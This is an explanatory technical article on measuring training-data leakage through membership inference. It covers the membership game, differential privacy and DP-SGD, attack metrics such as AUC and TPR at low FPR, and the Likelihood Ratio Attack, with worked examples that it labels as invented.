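# Measuring how much a trained model leaks about its training data: attack metrics, membership advantage and privacy audits

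## Training data leakage, the membership game and differential privacy

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function fits a collection of records, such as labelled photographs, patient histories or web pages. Most of what the model learns also applies to data outside the collection. But training can also leave traces of particular records in the weights, and someone who queries the finished model can sometimes find them. Researchers call this training data leakage. A hospital or company that wants to share a model trained on personal data needs to know how much the model leaks. Two tools help with this. Attacks try to extract the information, and differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much an attacker could ever extract.

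### What counts as leakage

A model can reveal a good deal about a person without leaking anything about them. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives the example of a smoker called Mary, whose insurance premiums go up after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Taking part in the study did her no harm, because the finding concerns smokers in general and her premiums would have gone up anyway.

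*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) defines leakage as the extent to which an output depends on one individual's data, whether or not anyone exploits it. The natural check is to produce the output twice, once with the person's records and once without, and compare. The EDPB (2026), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, proposes this comparison in its draft guidelines on anonymisation. If a conclusion about someone follows only from the version made with their records, then it relies on those records. In one of the board's examples, a bank uses an anonymised loan history to judge a new applicant a bad risk. The applicant was never in the history, so the conclusion comes from the population at large.

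Because the starting weights and the order of the records vary randomly, two training runs on identical data produce different models. Comparing one model trained with a record to one trained without it therefore shows little about that record's effect. The test is whether including the record changes the probability of ending up with one sort of model rather than another.

In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record and wants to learn whether it was a member, meaning that it was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a member's record and uses the model to infer the rest, such as a genotype. In reconstruction, usually called extraction for language models, the attacker recovers whole training records. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a systematisation of this literature, also lists property inference, where the attacker wants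 a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the testing environment that produced the samples for a malware detector. Such a fact can matter commercially, but it is not about any one person's record.

Leaking membership is harmful when everyone in the dataset has something in common. If a model's training data consists of patients with a particular infection, anyone who can show that your record was a member learns that you were infected. For a dataset of random web pages, membership may be the least worrying kind of leak.

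### The membership game

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) framed membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker, much as cryptographers do when they define the security of a cipher. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a close variant, which runs as follows.

1. The challenger draws a training dataset at random from a larger population of records and trains a model on it. This is the target model, the one whose leakage is at issue.
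2. The challenger flips a fair coin and keeps the result hidden.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a random member. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the population, one that is not in the training data (a non-member).
4. The challenger hands the record to the attacker, together with its correct label, and lets the attacker query the model. The attacker may also draw further records from the same population.
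5. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member", and wins if the answer matches the coin.

An attacker who ignores the model wins half the time on average, so if an attacker reliably does better, the model is leaking information about membership.

Small changes to the rules can invalidate this reasoning. Yeom and colleagues draw the tails record from the whole population, including the training data, to avoid a problem with the rule in step 3. Suppose one record makes up half the population. It will almost certainly be in the training data, so under that rule it will almost never be drawn as a non-member, and an attacker can guess that it is a member without using the model. The two versions agree when every record is rare, and people use both in practice.

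What the game measures also depends on the attacker's access and on how the record is chosen. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, while a white-box attacker also has its weights. Choosing the record at random, as in step 3, measures the average risk. If the attacker may choose the record, the game measures something closer to the worst case, because the attacker will pick an outlier that the model would probably get wrong unless it had been in the training data. Access to the population, in step 4, lets the attacker train shadow models on similar data, with or without a given record, to see how membership changes a model's behaviour.

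### From a score to two error rates

Attackers rarely produce a bare yes or no. They compute a score for each record and answer "member" when the score passes a threshold. The simplest attack of this kind uses the loss, the number that training tries to push down. For a classifier, the loss on a record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01; if it gives it 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. Since training lowers the loss on members in particular, a low loss is a hint of membership. The low-loss attack flags a record (x, y), with y the correct label, whenever

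$$-\ell(f(x), y) > \tau$$

where f is the model, ℓ the loss and τ the threshold.

The attack needs one query per record and no shadow models. Yeom and colleagues set the threshold at the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. On ordinary image classifiers, this attack does better than random guessing.

To see how the threshold works, suppose a tester has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members and tries three settings. The figures are invented.

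| Flag if the loss is below | Probability given to the correct label is above | Members flagged | Non-members flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 300 | 240 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 650 | 480 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 980 | 880 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attacker correctly flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly flags. With the threshold at 0.1, the TPR is 65% and the FPR is 48%. A stricter threshold lowers both rates. The two rates need to be read together, because an attacker who flags every record has a TPR of 100% but also an FPR of 100%. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random guessing gives the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

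### Why testers settle on membership

Membership tests are used partly because they are convenient. The tester knows which records were members, the answer is yes or no, and a coin flip decides whether the record is a member, so guessing without any information is right half the time. Other attacks lack such a clean baseline. For example, guessing an attribute that nearly everyone shares is nearly always right, even without the model. Membership tests also need no change to training, whereas some other measurements require the developer to plant special records beforehand.

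More ambitious attacks can usually be turned into membership attacks too. Suppose an attacker can guess a patient's genotype from the rest of the record, and guesses correctly more often for members than for non-members. To test whether a complete record belongs to a member, the attacker hides the genotype, guesses it, and answers "member" if the guess is right. The test's TPR is the guess's success rate on members, and its FPR is the success rate on non-members, so TPR minus FPR equals the gap between the two success rates. Yeom and colleagues proved this result, which implies that a model that resists every membership attack also resists every attribute attack, if success means doing better on members than on non-members.

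Salem and colleagues show that a model can resist ordinary membership attacks and still be open to reconstruction. In the standard formal version of reconstruction, the attacker already holds every training record except the target, which is far more than the attacker has in the ordinary membership game. If the membership attacker has matching knowledge, a successful reconstruction attack can be used to infer membership. In what Salem and colleagues call the strong membership game, the attacker knows the rest of the dataset and two candidate records, exactly one of which the challenger added before training. An attacker with a reconstruction method runs it and picks whichever candidate is closer to the result. If the reconstruction is closer to the true record than half the distance between the candidates 90% of the time, the attacker wins at least 90% of the games.

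Membership inference is therefore a good proxy for the worse attacks, but only when the test assumes a strong enough attacker. Salem and colleagues also consider the game behind differential privacy, which gives the attacker even more power by letting them choose both candidate records and the rest of the dataset. Resistance to this attack implies resistance to every other attack in their catalogue except property inference.

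### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is formally a property of a procedure, such as a method for training models, that limits how much one record can change the probabilities of the procedure's outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes DP as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset.

The definition compares neighbouring datasets, which differ in a single record. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call neighbouring datasets "adjacent" and define them as two datasets where adding one record to one produces the other. Yeom and colleagues instead replace one record with another. The choice affects the numbers in a guarantee, so the guarantee should state which version it uses. It should also state whether it covers one record or everything that one person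 contributed, because a guarantee for single records gives weaker protection to someone who contributed fifty.

A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The probabilities come from the randomness in training, not the data. Because D and D′ can trade places, the limit works in both directions. The parameter ε sets the largest factor by which the two probabilities may differ, which is about 1.1 for an ε of 0.1, about 2.7 for an ε of 1, and nearly 3,000 for an ε of 8. The limit applies to every attack because S can be any set, including the set of models that would lead a particular attacker to answer "member". It also holds whatever else the attacker knows.

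Abadi and colleagues describe the parameter δ as the probability with which the plain ε guarantee may fail, and they want it to be smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. At δ = 1/n, a procedure that is clearly not private, such as publishing one training record at random, would meet the definition even with ε = 0.

Ordinary training does not satisfy the definition for any useful ε, so developers have to change it. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, the most common way is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent takes a batch of records at each step, computes for each one the gradient (the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the loss on that record), and moves the weights along the average. DP-SGD adds two operations:

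- It clips each record's gradient to a maximum length C. With C at 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. No record can pull the weights further than C allows.
- It adds random noise from a bell curve to the sum of the clipped gradients. The standard deviation of the noise is σC, where σ is the noise multiplier that the developer chooses, so the noise grows with the largest pull any single record could have had.

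*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), on verifying private training on older graphics chips, describes clipping each record's gradient and adding noise, the same two operations that Abadi and colleagues used a decade earlier. These steps make the model less accurate, and they slow training because the computer has to calculate a separate gradient for every record.

Each step weakens the privacy guarantee, and the developer has to add up the loss over the whole run. That total is hard to bound tightly. Abadi and colleagues consider 10,000 steps, each on a random 1% of the data, with σ at 4 and δ at one in 100,000. The best general theorem then available gave an ε of about 9.34. Their method, which tracks the effect of the noise in more detail, gave about 1.26.

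Both figures describe the same training, with the same noise and the same leakage, but one comes from a better proof. A proved ε is an upper limit on leakage that holds against every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet, provided that the developer implemented the procedure correctly. The limit can be far above the actual leakage.

If an attacker wins the membership game more often than luck or a biased choice of test records can explain, that result gives a lower bound on how much the model leaks. As Brännvall and colleagues put it, a failed attack shows only that this attack, under its assumptions, found no leakage. Yeom and colleagues built an extreme case, a training algorithm that uses a secret key to compute extra training points from each real record. Anyone who has the key can query those points and learn who was a member. The image classifiers they trained this way lost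 very little accuracy. On ordinary records such a model behaves much like a normally trained one, so a low-loss attack could find almost no leakage even though someone with the key could identify the members.

The leakage of a training procedure therefore lies between the amount revealed by the best attack and the upper bound given by the best proof. A privacy audit converts an attack's success into a lower bound on ε, which a tester can compare with the proved upper bound.

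## Attack accuracy, area under the curve and membership advantage

An attack's TPR and FPR both change with the threshold, so researchers have usually summarized them in a single number to compare attacks or models. The common choices are balanced accuracy, membership advantage and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Each averages over every record in the test, which makes it easy to estimate but means that a handful of badly exposed people barely changes the result.

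### Definitions

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers on a test set with as many members as non-members. It is also the attacker's chance of winning the membership game. On heads, the attacker wins by flagging a member, which happens with probability TPR. On tails, the attacker wins by leaving a non-member unflagged, which happens with probability 1 − FPR. The coin is fair, so

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TPR} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{FPR})$$

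Guessing scores 50%. Yeom and colleagues rescaled the figure so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1, and called the result membership advantage. Doubling the accuracy and subtracting 1 leaves the difference between the two rates:

$$\text{advantage} = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1 = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

An accuracy of 60% is therefore the same result as an advantage of 0.20.

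Accuracy and membership advantage both depend on the threshold. In the invented low-loss example above, thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0 give advantages of 0.06, 0.17 and 0.10. An attacker who wants the highest accuracy will choose 0.1 and wrongly flag 48% of the non-members. The *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) criticizes accuracy as a target partly because tuning for it can raise the FPR.

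Some papers report the best balanced accuracy over all thresholds, as *DIME* (2026) does for attacks on image generators. This overstates what a real attacker could achieve, because finding the best threshold requires knowing which examples were members. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares this figure with the accuracy an attacker gets by choosing the threshold on shadow models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one attack's accuracy fell from 66.2% with the best threshold to 60.6% with the threshold chosen on shadow models.

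The AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Joining the three points of the invented example with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.59.

### Overfitting and leakage

A model overfits when it does much better on its training records than on new ones. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records. Yeom and colleagues proved that, when the loss is bounded, a simple attack achieves a membership advantage proportional to this gap.

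Suppose that the loss can never exceed some bound B. The attacker looks up the model's loss on the record, answers "non-member" with probability loss/B, and otherwise answers "member". The TPR is then 1 minus the average member loss divided by B, and the FPR is 1 minus the average non-member loss divided by B. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{average non-member loss} - \text{average member loss}}{B} = \frac{\text{generalisation gap}}{B}$$

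where the averages run over all the training sets that the challenger might have drawn.

For a classifier, one can count the loss as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that B is 1. The attacker then flags every record that the model classifies correctly, and the advantage is simply training accuracy minus test accuracy. A model that is right on all of its training records and on 80% of new ones gives the attacker an advantage of 0.20. The gap in accuracy is therefore a floor under the leakage. A better attack may find more. (The logarithmic loss that the low-loss attack uses has no upper bound, so the theorem does not cover it directly.)

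Yeom and colleagues derived a similar result for models that predict a number, such as a drug dose, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. If the attacker knows the spread of the errors on members and on new records, the advantage depends only on the ratio of the two. The advantage is 0 when the spreads are equal and about 0.32 when errors on new records spread twice as widely as errors on members.

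They then tested the link on real data. For linear regression and decision trees, on datasets that included the warfarin doses of 4,819 patients, the measured advantage agreed with the formula when the attacker knew both spreads. For neural networks that classify images, the low-loss attack caught more than 99% of members on all three image collections. Its precision, the share of flagged records that really were members, was 50.5% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 69.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on CIFAR-100 (100 categories). With equal numbers of members and non-members, those figures imply advantages of about 0.02, 0.55 and 0.85. An earlier attack that needed hundreds of shadow models had only slightly higher precision on the first two collections, but exceeded 99% on the third.

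Overfitting is therefore sufficient but not necessary for leakage. Yeom and colleagues showed this with their rigged training algorithm, which lets the holder of a secret key identify members. The gap between training and test accuracy was at most 0.05 on MNIST but reached 0.82 on CIFAR-100. Once the networks were large enough, the key holder had a membership advantage of at least 0.9 on every dataset, so the gap did not indicate how much they could learn.

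That result concerns sabotage, so it doesn't show how closely leakage follows the gap in ordinary training. Carlini and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 models and found that the more overfit ones were generally easier to attack. But some models with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in the share of members that an attacker could pick out at an FPR of 0.1%. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, measured the same share across more than 1,000 models and concluded that better generalisation does reduce leakage. Their most useful tool was data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, for example by cropping or flipping them. Without it, the gap was 23 percentage points and the attack picked out 19.56% of members. With all the augmentations they tried, the gap was 6 points and the attack picked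 out 0.18%.

Their figures also include an exception, in which mirroring images with no other augmentation left a gap of 26 points, wider than with no augmentation at all, yet the attack's share fell to 4.52%. A wide gap proves that a model leaks, because the simple attack will work on it, but it does not show how many people an attacker could confidently identify. A narrow gap does not prove that a model leaks or that it doesn't.

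### Two attacks with the same test set

Suppose a tester has 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members and tries two attacks, L and S.

| Attack | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Balanced accuracy | Advantage | Share of flagged records that are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% | 0.20 | 60% |
| S | 100 | 1 | 50.5% | 0.0099 | 99% |

By accuracy or advantage, L is a moderately good attack and S is barely better than random guessing, but a flag from S reveals more about the person flagged. Before either attack, the probability that this person was a member was 50%. A flag from L raises it to 60%, and the person can plausibly deny membership because L also flagged 4,000 people who were not in the data. A flag from S raises it to 99%. If the members are patients with a particular infection, S has in effect disclosed 100 diagnoses.

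Accuracy doesn't reflect this because it gives every mistake the same weight. The 9,900 members that S fails to flag lower its accuracy, but those people have lost no privacy, and the attacker can ignore every record that S leaves unflagged. Someone using L has 10,000 flags and can't tell which 6,000 are right.

L is not harmless. An insurer that only wanted to adjust thousands of prices slightly might profit from 60% odds without caring which guesses were correct. But most of the harms that make membership sensitive need a confident statement about a particular person, and L cannot supply one. (Both percentages in the last column assume that half of the candidates are members. Both fall if members are rarer.)

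### The low-loss attack on a real classifier

Carlini and colleagues found a real attack that resembles L but is worse. They trained a classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, held back another 25,000 as non-members, and used standard techniques to limit overfitting. The model classified 92% of new images correctly. The low-loss attack had a balanced accuracy of about 60% against this model.

Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should be most reliable, only 48% were members, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack identified no members, and it did no better than guessing at any FPR below 20%.

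The 60% came from the high-loss end of the scale. Among the 1% of images with the highest loss, "non-member" was always the right answer. This makes sense because training would normally have corrected a bad mistake on an image the model had seen. A confident, correct prediction is much weaker evidence of membership, because a good classifier will be sure about an ordinary picture of a truck whether or not that picture was in its training data. The low-loss attack is therefore good at showing that someone's data was not used for training, which is usually less harmful than showing that it was.

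Accuracy can also rank attacks in the wrong order. In the same comparison, Carlini and colleagues tested an older attack that makes confident guesses only about outliers, the images least like the others. Its balanced accuracy was 53.5%, against 59.4% for the low-loss attack, but at an FPR of 0.1% it found 2.2% of the members and the low-loss attack found none.

Chen and colleagues saw the same lopsidedness in 2026. Their best simple threshold attack on CIFAR-10, which combines the model's uncertainty with the correct label, had 66.2% accuracy but identified only 0.41% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. When used to identify non-members instead, it found 17% of them while misclassifying 0.1% of members. LiRA, Carlini and colleagues' shadow-model attack, had a lower accuracy of 59.2% but identified 1.38% of members at the same FPR.

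The two measures sometimes agree. On CIFAR-100, the threshold attack beat LiRA on both, with 82.0% accuracy against 74.2%, and 8.9% of members caught against 2.5%. That comparison may understate LiRA's performance, since Chen and colleagues trained five shadow models for the attacks that needed them, while Carlini and colleagues, who mostly used 256, found that LiRA weakens quickly with fewer than 64. Even so, a reader could not tell from the accuracies alone that the two measures rank the attacks differently on one dataset and the same on the other.

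### Why the AUC has the same weakness

The AUC weights all parts of the FPR axis equally. The region where the FPR is at most 0.1% can therefore contribute at most 0.001 to the area, even if the attack identifies every member there. The half of the graph where the FPR is above 50% counts for far more, and it supplies three quarters of the area for random guessing. An attacker whose claims need to be believed would not operate in that half, because the attack would wrongly flag most non-members as members.

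Attack S shows the effect exactly. Suppose that S puts its 101 flagged records at the top and ranks the rest at random. The ROC curve is then two straight lines, one from the bottom left corner to the point for S, and one from there to the top right corner. The area under them is

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

which is the balanced accuracy again. S gets an AUC of 0.505 and L, treated the same way, gets 0.60.

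*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on CIFAR-10 models using a pool of 25,000 members and 55,000 non-members, without telling the attacker how the developer had trained the model. Five of the attacks, including the paper's own, had an AUC of 0.80 or 0.81. At an FPR of 0.01%, which allows about five non-members to be wrongly identified as members, the weakest of the five found 0.05% of the members (about 13) and the strongest found 2.76% (about 690). The strongest was the paper's own attack, which reads the model's weights and needs no shadow models, so the set-up suited it. That affects how the attacks should be ranked, but it does not account for the roughly fiftyfold difference between attacks with nearly the same AUC.

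### What averages are still good for

An average metric such as the AUC uses every record, so it is stable on small test sets. *AudioTrace* (2026) tested models trained on sound recordings, using 640 members and 645 non-members. With 645 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% would allow less than one false positive, which is too few for a useful estimate. The study therefore reports the AUC together with the TPR at an FPR of 5%, which allows about 32 false positives. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5 on a reasonable number of records, the model leaks something, even if no single record can be identified as a member with confidence.

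Balanced accuracy also suits cases where false positives and false negatives are about equally serious, and Chen and colleagues keep it for that purpose. Membership advantage is useful in theoretical work because it connects leakage to the generalisation gap and because a differential privacy guarantee limits how large it can be.

Averaging attack results over training sets hides less of a person's exposure than averaging them over people. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) tested a model that reads a table of labelled records each time it makes a prediction, so a member is a row in that table. The test used 4,000 random tables drawn from 1,014 maternal health records, with each record in exactly half of them, and computed a separate AUC for every record. A badly exposed patient therefore has a high AUC that isn't averaged with those of the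 other 1,013.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still report average-case metrics, but differ in how much weight they give them. *AutoMIA* (2026), which uses AI agents to devise attacks, leads with the AUC and puts accuracy and the TPR at a 5% FPR in an appendix. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) also uses the AUC as its main metric, but reports the TPR at an FPR of at most 5% beside it. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, recommend reporting the AUC alongside the TPR at fixed FPRs such as 0.1% and 1%, if the test set is large enough.

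Other papers give the AUC less weight. *LeakBoost* (2026) includes it mainly for comparison with older studies, and prefers a partial AUC that covers only the low-FPR end of the curve. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025), which studies attackers who lack examples of some categories, reports the full AUC only in an appendix, alongside a version cut off at an FPR of 5%. In its tests, one method was clearly the best at low FPRs on every dataset, but no method consistently had the highest full AUC.

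## True-positive rate at a low false-positive rate

Carlini and colleagues proposed fixing the FPR at a very low value, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and reporting the TPR there, to test whether an attacker can identify any members with confidence. The tester sets a threshold on the membership score so that only the chosen share of non-members score above it. The TPR is the share of members that score above the same threshold. A TPR of 8% at an FPR of 0.1% means that the attack correctly flags 80 of every 1,000 members and wrongly flags 1 of every 1,000 non-members. Random guessing would have a TPR of 0.1% at that FPR.

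### The case for a low rate

Suppose an attacker has a language model generate 100,000 passages and then tries to pick out the few that it copied from its training data. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the attacker wrongly picks about 5,000 passages, which could easily outnumber the correct ones. At 0.1%, about 100 are wrong. An attacker who misses a copied passage loses only that passage, but each false positive makes the whole collection less believable. Designers of spam filters and malware detectors aim for low false-positive rates for similar reasons.

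Carlini and colleagues also argue that confidently identifying a few people in a sensitive medical dataset is a breach, even if the attack reveals nothing about the rest. The TPR at a low FPR reflects such a breach. The invented attack S has an AUC of only 0.505, but its TPR of 1% at an FPR of 0.01% is 100 times that of random guessing.

Precision would express the attacker's confidence more directly than TPR and FPR, but unlike them, it depends on the share of members among the candidates, which the tester often doesn't know. Some earlier papers reported precision along with the share of members found. Carlini and colleagues found that the equivalent FPRs were between 3% and 40%.

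When missing a member is worse than a false alarm, the rate to fix at a low value is the false-negative rate, not the FPR. Chen and colleagues give the example of a copyright owner who wants to find every work a developer may have used and can check the flagged works afterwards. They fix the share of members missed at 0.1% and report how many non-members the attack rules out. The choice of which error rate to fix matters a great deal. On their CIFAR-100 model, a simple threshold attack ruled out 60.7% of non-members, while LiRA ruled out only 2.0%.

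### Logarithmic ROC curves

On an ordinary ROC plot, FPRs below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the width, so a curve that rises steeply there looks the same as one that does not. Carlini and colleagues draw both axes on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.001% to 0.01% as much room as the range from 10% to 100%. Random guessing is still a straight diagonal line, and an attack that cannot confidently identify members falls to or below that line towards the left of the plot.

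"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends always publishing the whole ROC curve, with the TPR at a single FPR as an optional summary. The attack with the higher TPR at 1% FPR can have the lower TPR at 0.001%, so anyone who reports only one point can choose the one that favors their attack.

### The Likelihood Ratio Attack

Carlini and colleagues designed the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) to do well at the left end of the curve. The low-loss attack fails there because it holds easy and hard records to the same standard. LiRA instead asks how the model would behave on this particular record if it had trained on it, and how it would behave if it had not. The steps for one record are:

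1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them train on the record (the IN models) and half do not (the OUT models).
2. The attacker gives the record to every shadow model and notes p, the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.
3. The attacker converts each p to the logit scale, φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).
4. The attacker fits one bell curve (a Gaussian) to the IN values and another to the OUT values. This takes four numbers, which are a mean μ and a variance σ² for each curve.
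5. The attacker gives the record to the target model, converts its answer in the same way, and divides the height of the IN curve at that value by the height of the OUT curve.

The result is the likelihood ratio,

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

where φ_obs is the target model's converted answer. The attacker flags the record as a member if Λ is above a threshold, which is the same for all records.

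The third step is needed because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1 instead of following a bell curve. The loss, which is their negative logarithm, is also lopsided, but on the logit scale the values are roughly bell-shaped. Computing the logit involves 1 − p, and rounding makes 1 − p inaccurate when p is very close to 1, so Carlini and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the wrong labels instead. Different choices at this step changed the TPR at low FPRs by orders of magnitude, while the AUC stayed between 68% and 72%.

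The ratio in the last step comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. By this lemma, among all tests with a given FPR, the one with the highest TPR flags the cases where the ratio of the two probabilities is largest. To see why, suppose the attacker flags records whenever the target model gives a certain answer. This adds the probability of that answer under membership to the TPR, and its probability under non-membership to the FPR. The attacker therefore gets the highest TPR for a given FPR by starting with the answers where the first probability is largest relative to the second.

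The lemma does not guarantee that LiRA is the best possible attack. The ideal test would compare the probability of the whole trained model with and without the record in its training data, which nobody can calculate. LiRA instead uses only the model's output on that record and approximates the true distributions of that output with normal distributions.

Fitting bell curves lets the attacker reach very low FPRs with a manageable number of shadow models. If the attacker instead counted how many of N OUT models were as confident as the target model, the lowest FPR they could aim for would be 1/N, or about 0.4% with 256 models. A fitted curve gives estimates beyond the values the attacker has seen, but their accuracy depends on how well the curve's shape matches the true distribution.

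### A worked example

Suppose the attacker tests two photographs, one unusual and one ordinary. All the figures are invented.

| | Unusual photograph | Ordinary photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's probability for the correct label | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| The same on the logit scale | 3.89 | 4.60 |
| IN models: mean, variance | 4.0, 1.00 | 5.0, 1.00 |
| OUT models: mean, variance | 0.0, 2.25 | 4.5, 1.00 |
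| Height of the IN curve | 0.397 | 0.368 |
| Height of the OUT curve | 0.0092 | 0.397 |
| Likelihood ratio | 43 | 0.93 |

Models that never saw the unusual photograph give its correct label a probability of about 0.5, so the target model's 0.98 is surprising unless it trained on the photograph. The likelihood ratio is 43, which means a 98% chance that the photograph was a member, since a fair coin decides membership in the membership game. The target model is even more confident about the ordinary photograph, but models are about that confident whether or not they trained on it. The ordinary photograph's ratio is slightly below 1, which is weak evidence that it was not a member.

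The low-loss attack would rank the two in the opposite order, because the ordinary photograph has a loss of 0.010 and the unusual one 0.020.

### The offline version

The full attack takes a lot of compute if records arrive one at a time, because the attacker has to train new IN models for each new record or batch. Testing many known records at once takes less compute, because they can share shadow models. Carlini and colleagues split the dataset so that each record was in exactly half of the training sets, which let them use the same 256 shadow models for every record. A CIFAR-10 model takes about six minutes to train, so training all 256 one after another takes about 26 hours.

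In the offline version, the attacker trains only OUT models, before knowing which records to test. There is no IN curve, so the attacker calculates how likely a non-member would be to get an answer at least as confident as the target model's:

$$\Lambda_{\text{offline}} = 1 - \Pr[Z > \phi_{\text{obs}}], \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})$$

For the unusual photograph, that probability is about 0.5%, so the score is 0.995. An attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of only 0.1% would not flag the photograph, because flagging it would require the target model to give the correct label a probability slightly above 0.99. For the ordinary photograph, the probability is about 46%, so the score is 0.54, which is uninformative.

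The offline attack uses less information than the full attack, since it can't check whether the model's answer is typical of members. Its TPR was modestly lower in the original tests. At an FPR of 0.1%, it was 7.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.4% for the full attack, and 22.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 27.6%.

### Published results

Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA with 256 shadow models on image classifiers and on a small GPT-2 language model, which they trained on half a million sentences from WikiText-103.

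| Training data | Low-loss attack, TPR at 0.1% FPR | LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | LiRA, TPR at 0.001% FPR | LiRA, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 8.4% | 2.2% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0% | 27.6% | 11.2% | 82.6% |
| WikiText-103 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.09% | 65.6% |

On CIFAR-10, LiRA flagged about 2,100 of the 25,000 members with 25 false positives, so nearly 99% of its flags were correct. By balanced accuracy, the language model looks slightly more exposed than the CIFAR-10 model, but LiRA identified six times the share of members on CIFAR-10. These figures describe particular models under conditions that favour the attacker. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) found LiRA much weaker against models trained with stronger measures against overfitting.

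Carlini and colleagues also added LiRA's parts one at a time. On CIFAR-10, giving each record its own threshold, halfway between its average IN and OUT losses, raised the low-loss attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from zero to 1.7%. Adding the logit scale raised it to 1.9%, and adding the bell curves raised it to 5.6%. Querying the target model on mirrored and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%, because the model had trained on such copies too. One extra query, on the mirrored image, gave 7.5%, and going from 18 queries to 162 gave no gain.

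The parts of the attack depend on one another. On CIFAR-100, switching to the logit scale cut the TPR from 7.4% to 2.8%, but then adding the Gaussian curves raised it to 24.1%.

An outside attacker won't have the developer's data or know exactly how they trained the model. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA did just as well when its shadow models trained on separate data of the same kind, but its TPR fell when the data came from a different source. Guessing the wrong network architecture had a small effect, in one case lowering the TPR from 5% to 4%. Guessing the wrong data augmentation had the largest effect.

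Rahmani and colleagues found that imitating the target model's training more closely does not always help the attack. Against a model trained with one augmentation recipe, copying the recipe improved the attack up to fivefold. Against a model trained with every augmentation they tried, shadow models that did not copy the recipe worked better. The researchers suggest that the attacker cannot reproduce so many random alterations, and that the alterations also blur the differences between easy and hard images.

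### How many non-members a low rate needs

The expected number of false positives is the FPR multiplied by the number of non-members in the test. With the 25,000 non-members in Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR tests, an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 25 false positives, but an FPR of 0.001% corresponds to 0.25, which no threshold can produce.

They therefore repeated each attack ten times, which gives 250,000 tests of non-members and allows 2.5 false positives at a rate of 0.001%. The TPRs of 2.2% and 11.2% in the table above depend on how the two or three highest-scoring non-members scored, so one unusual image could change them noticeably. The ten repeats also drew on the same 50,000 images, so they are less informative than 250,000 different non-members would be. The WikiText figure is more reliable, since half a million non-members allow five false positives in a single run.

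| FPR | False positives expected with 25,000 non-members | Non-members needed to expect ten false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 250 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 25 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 2.5 | 100,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.25 | 1,000,000 |

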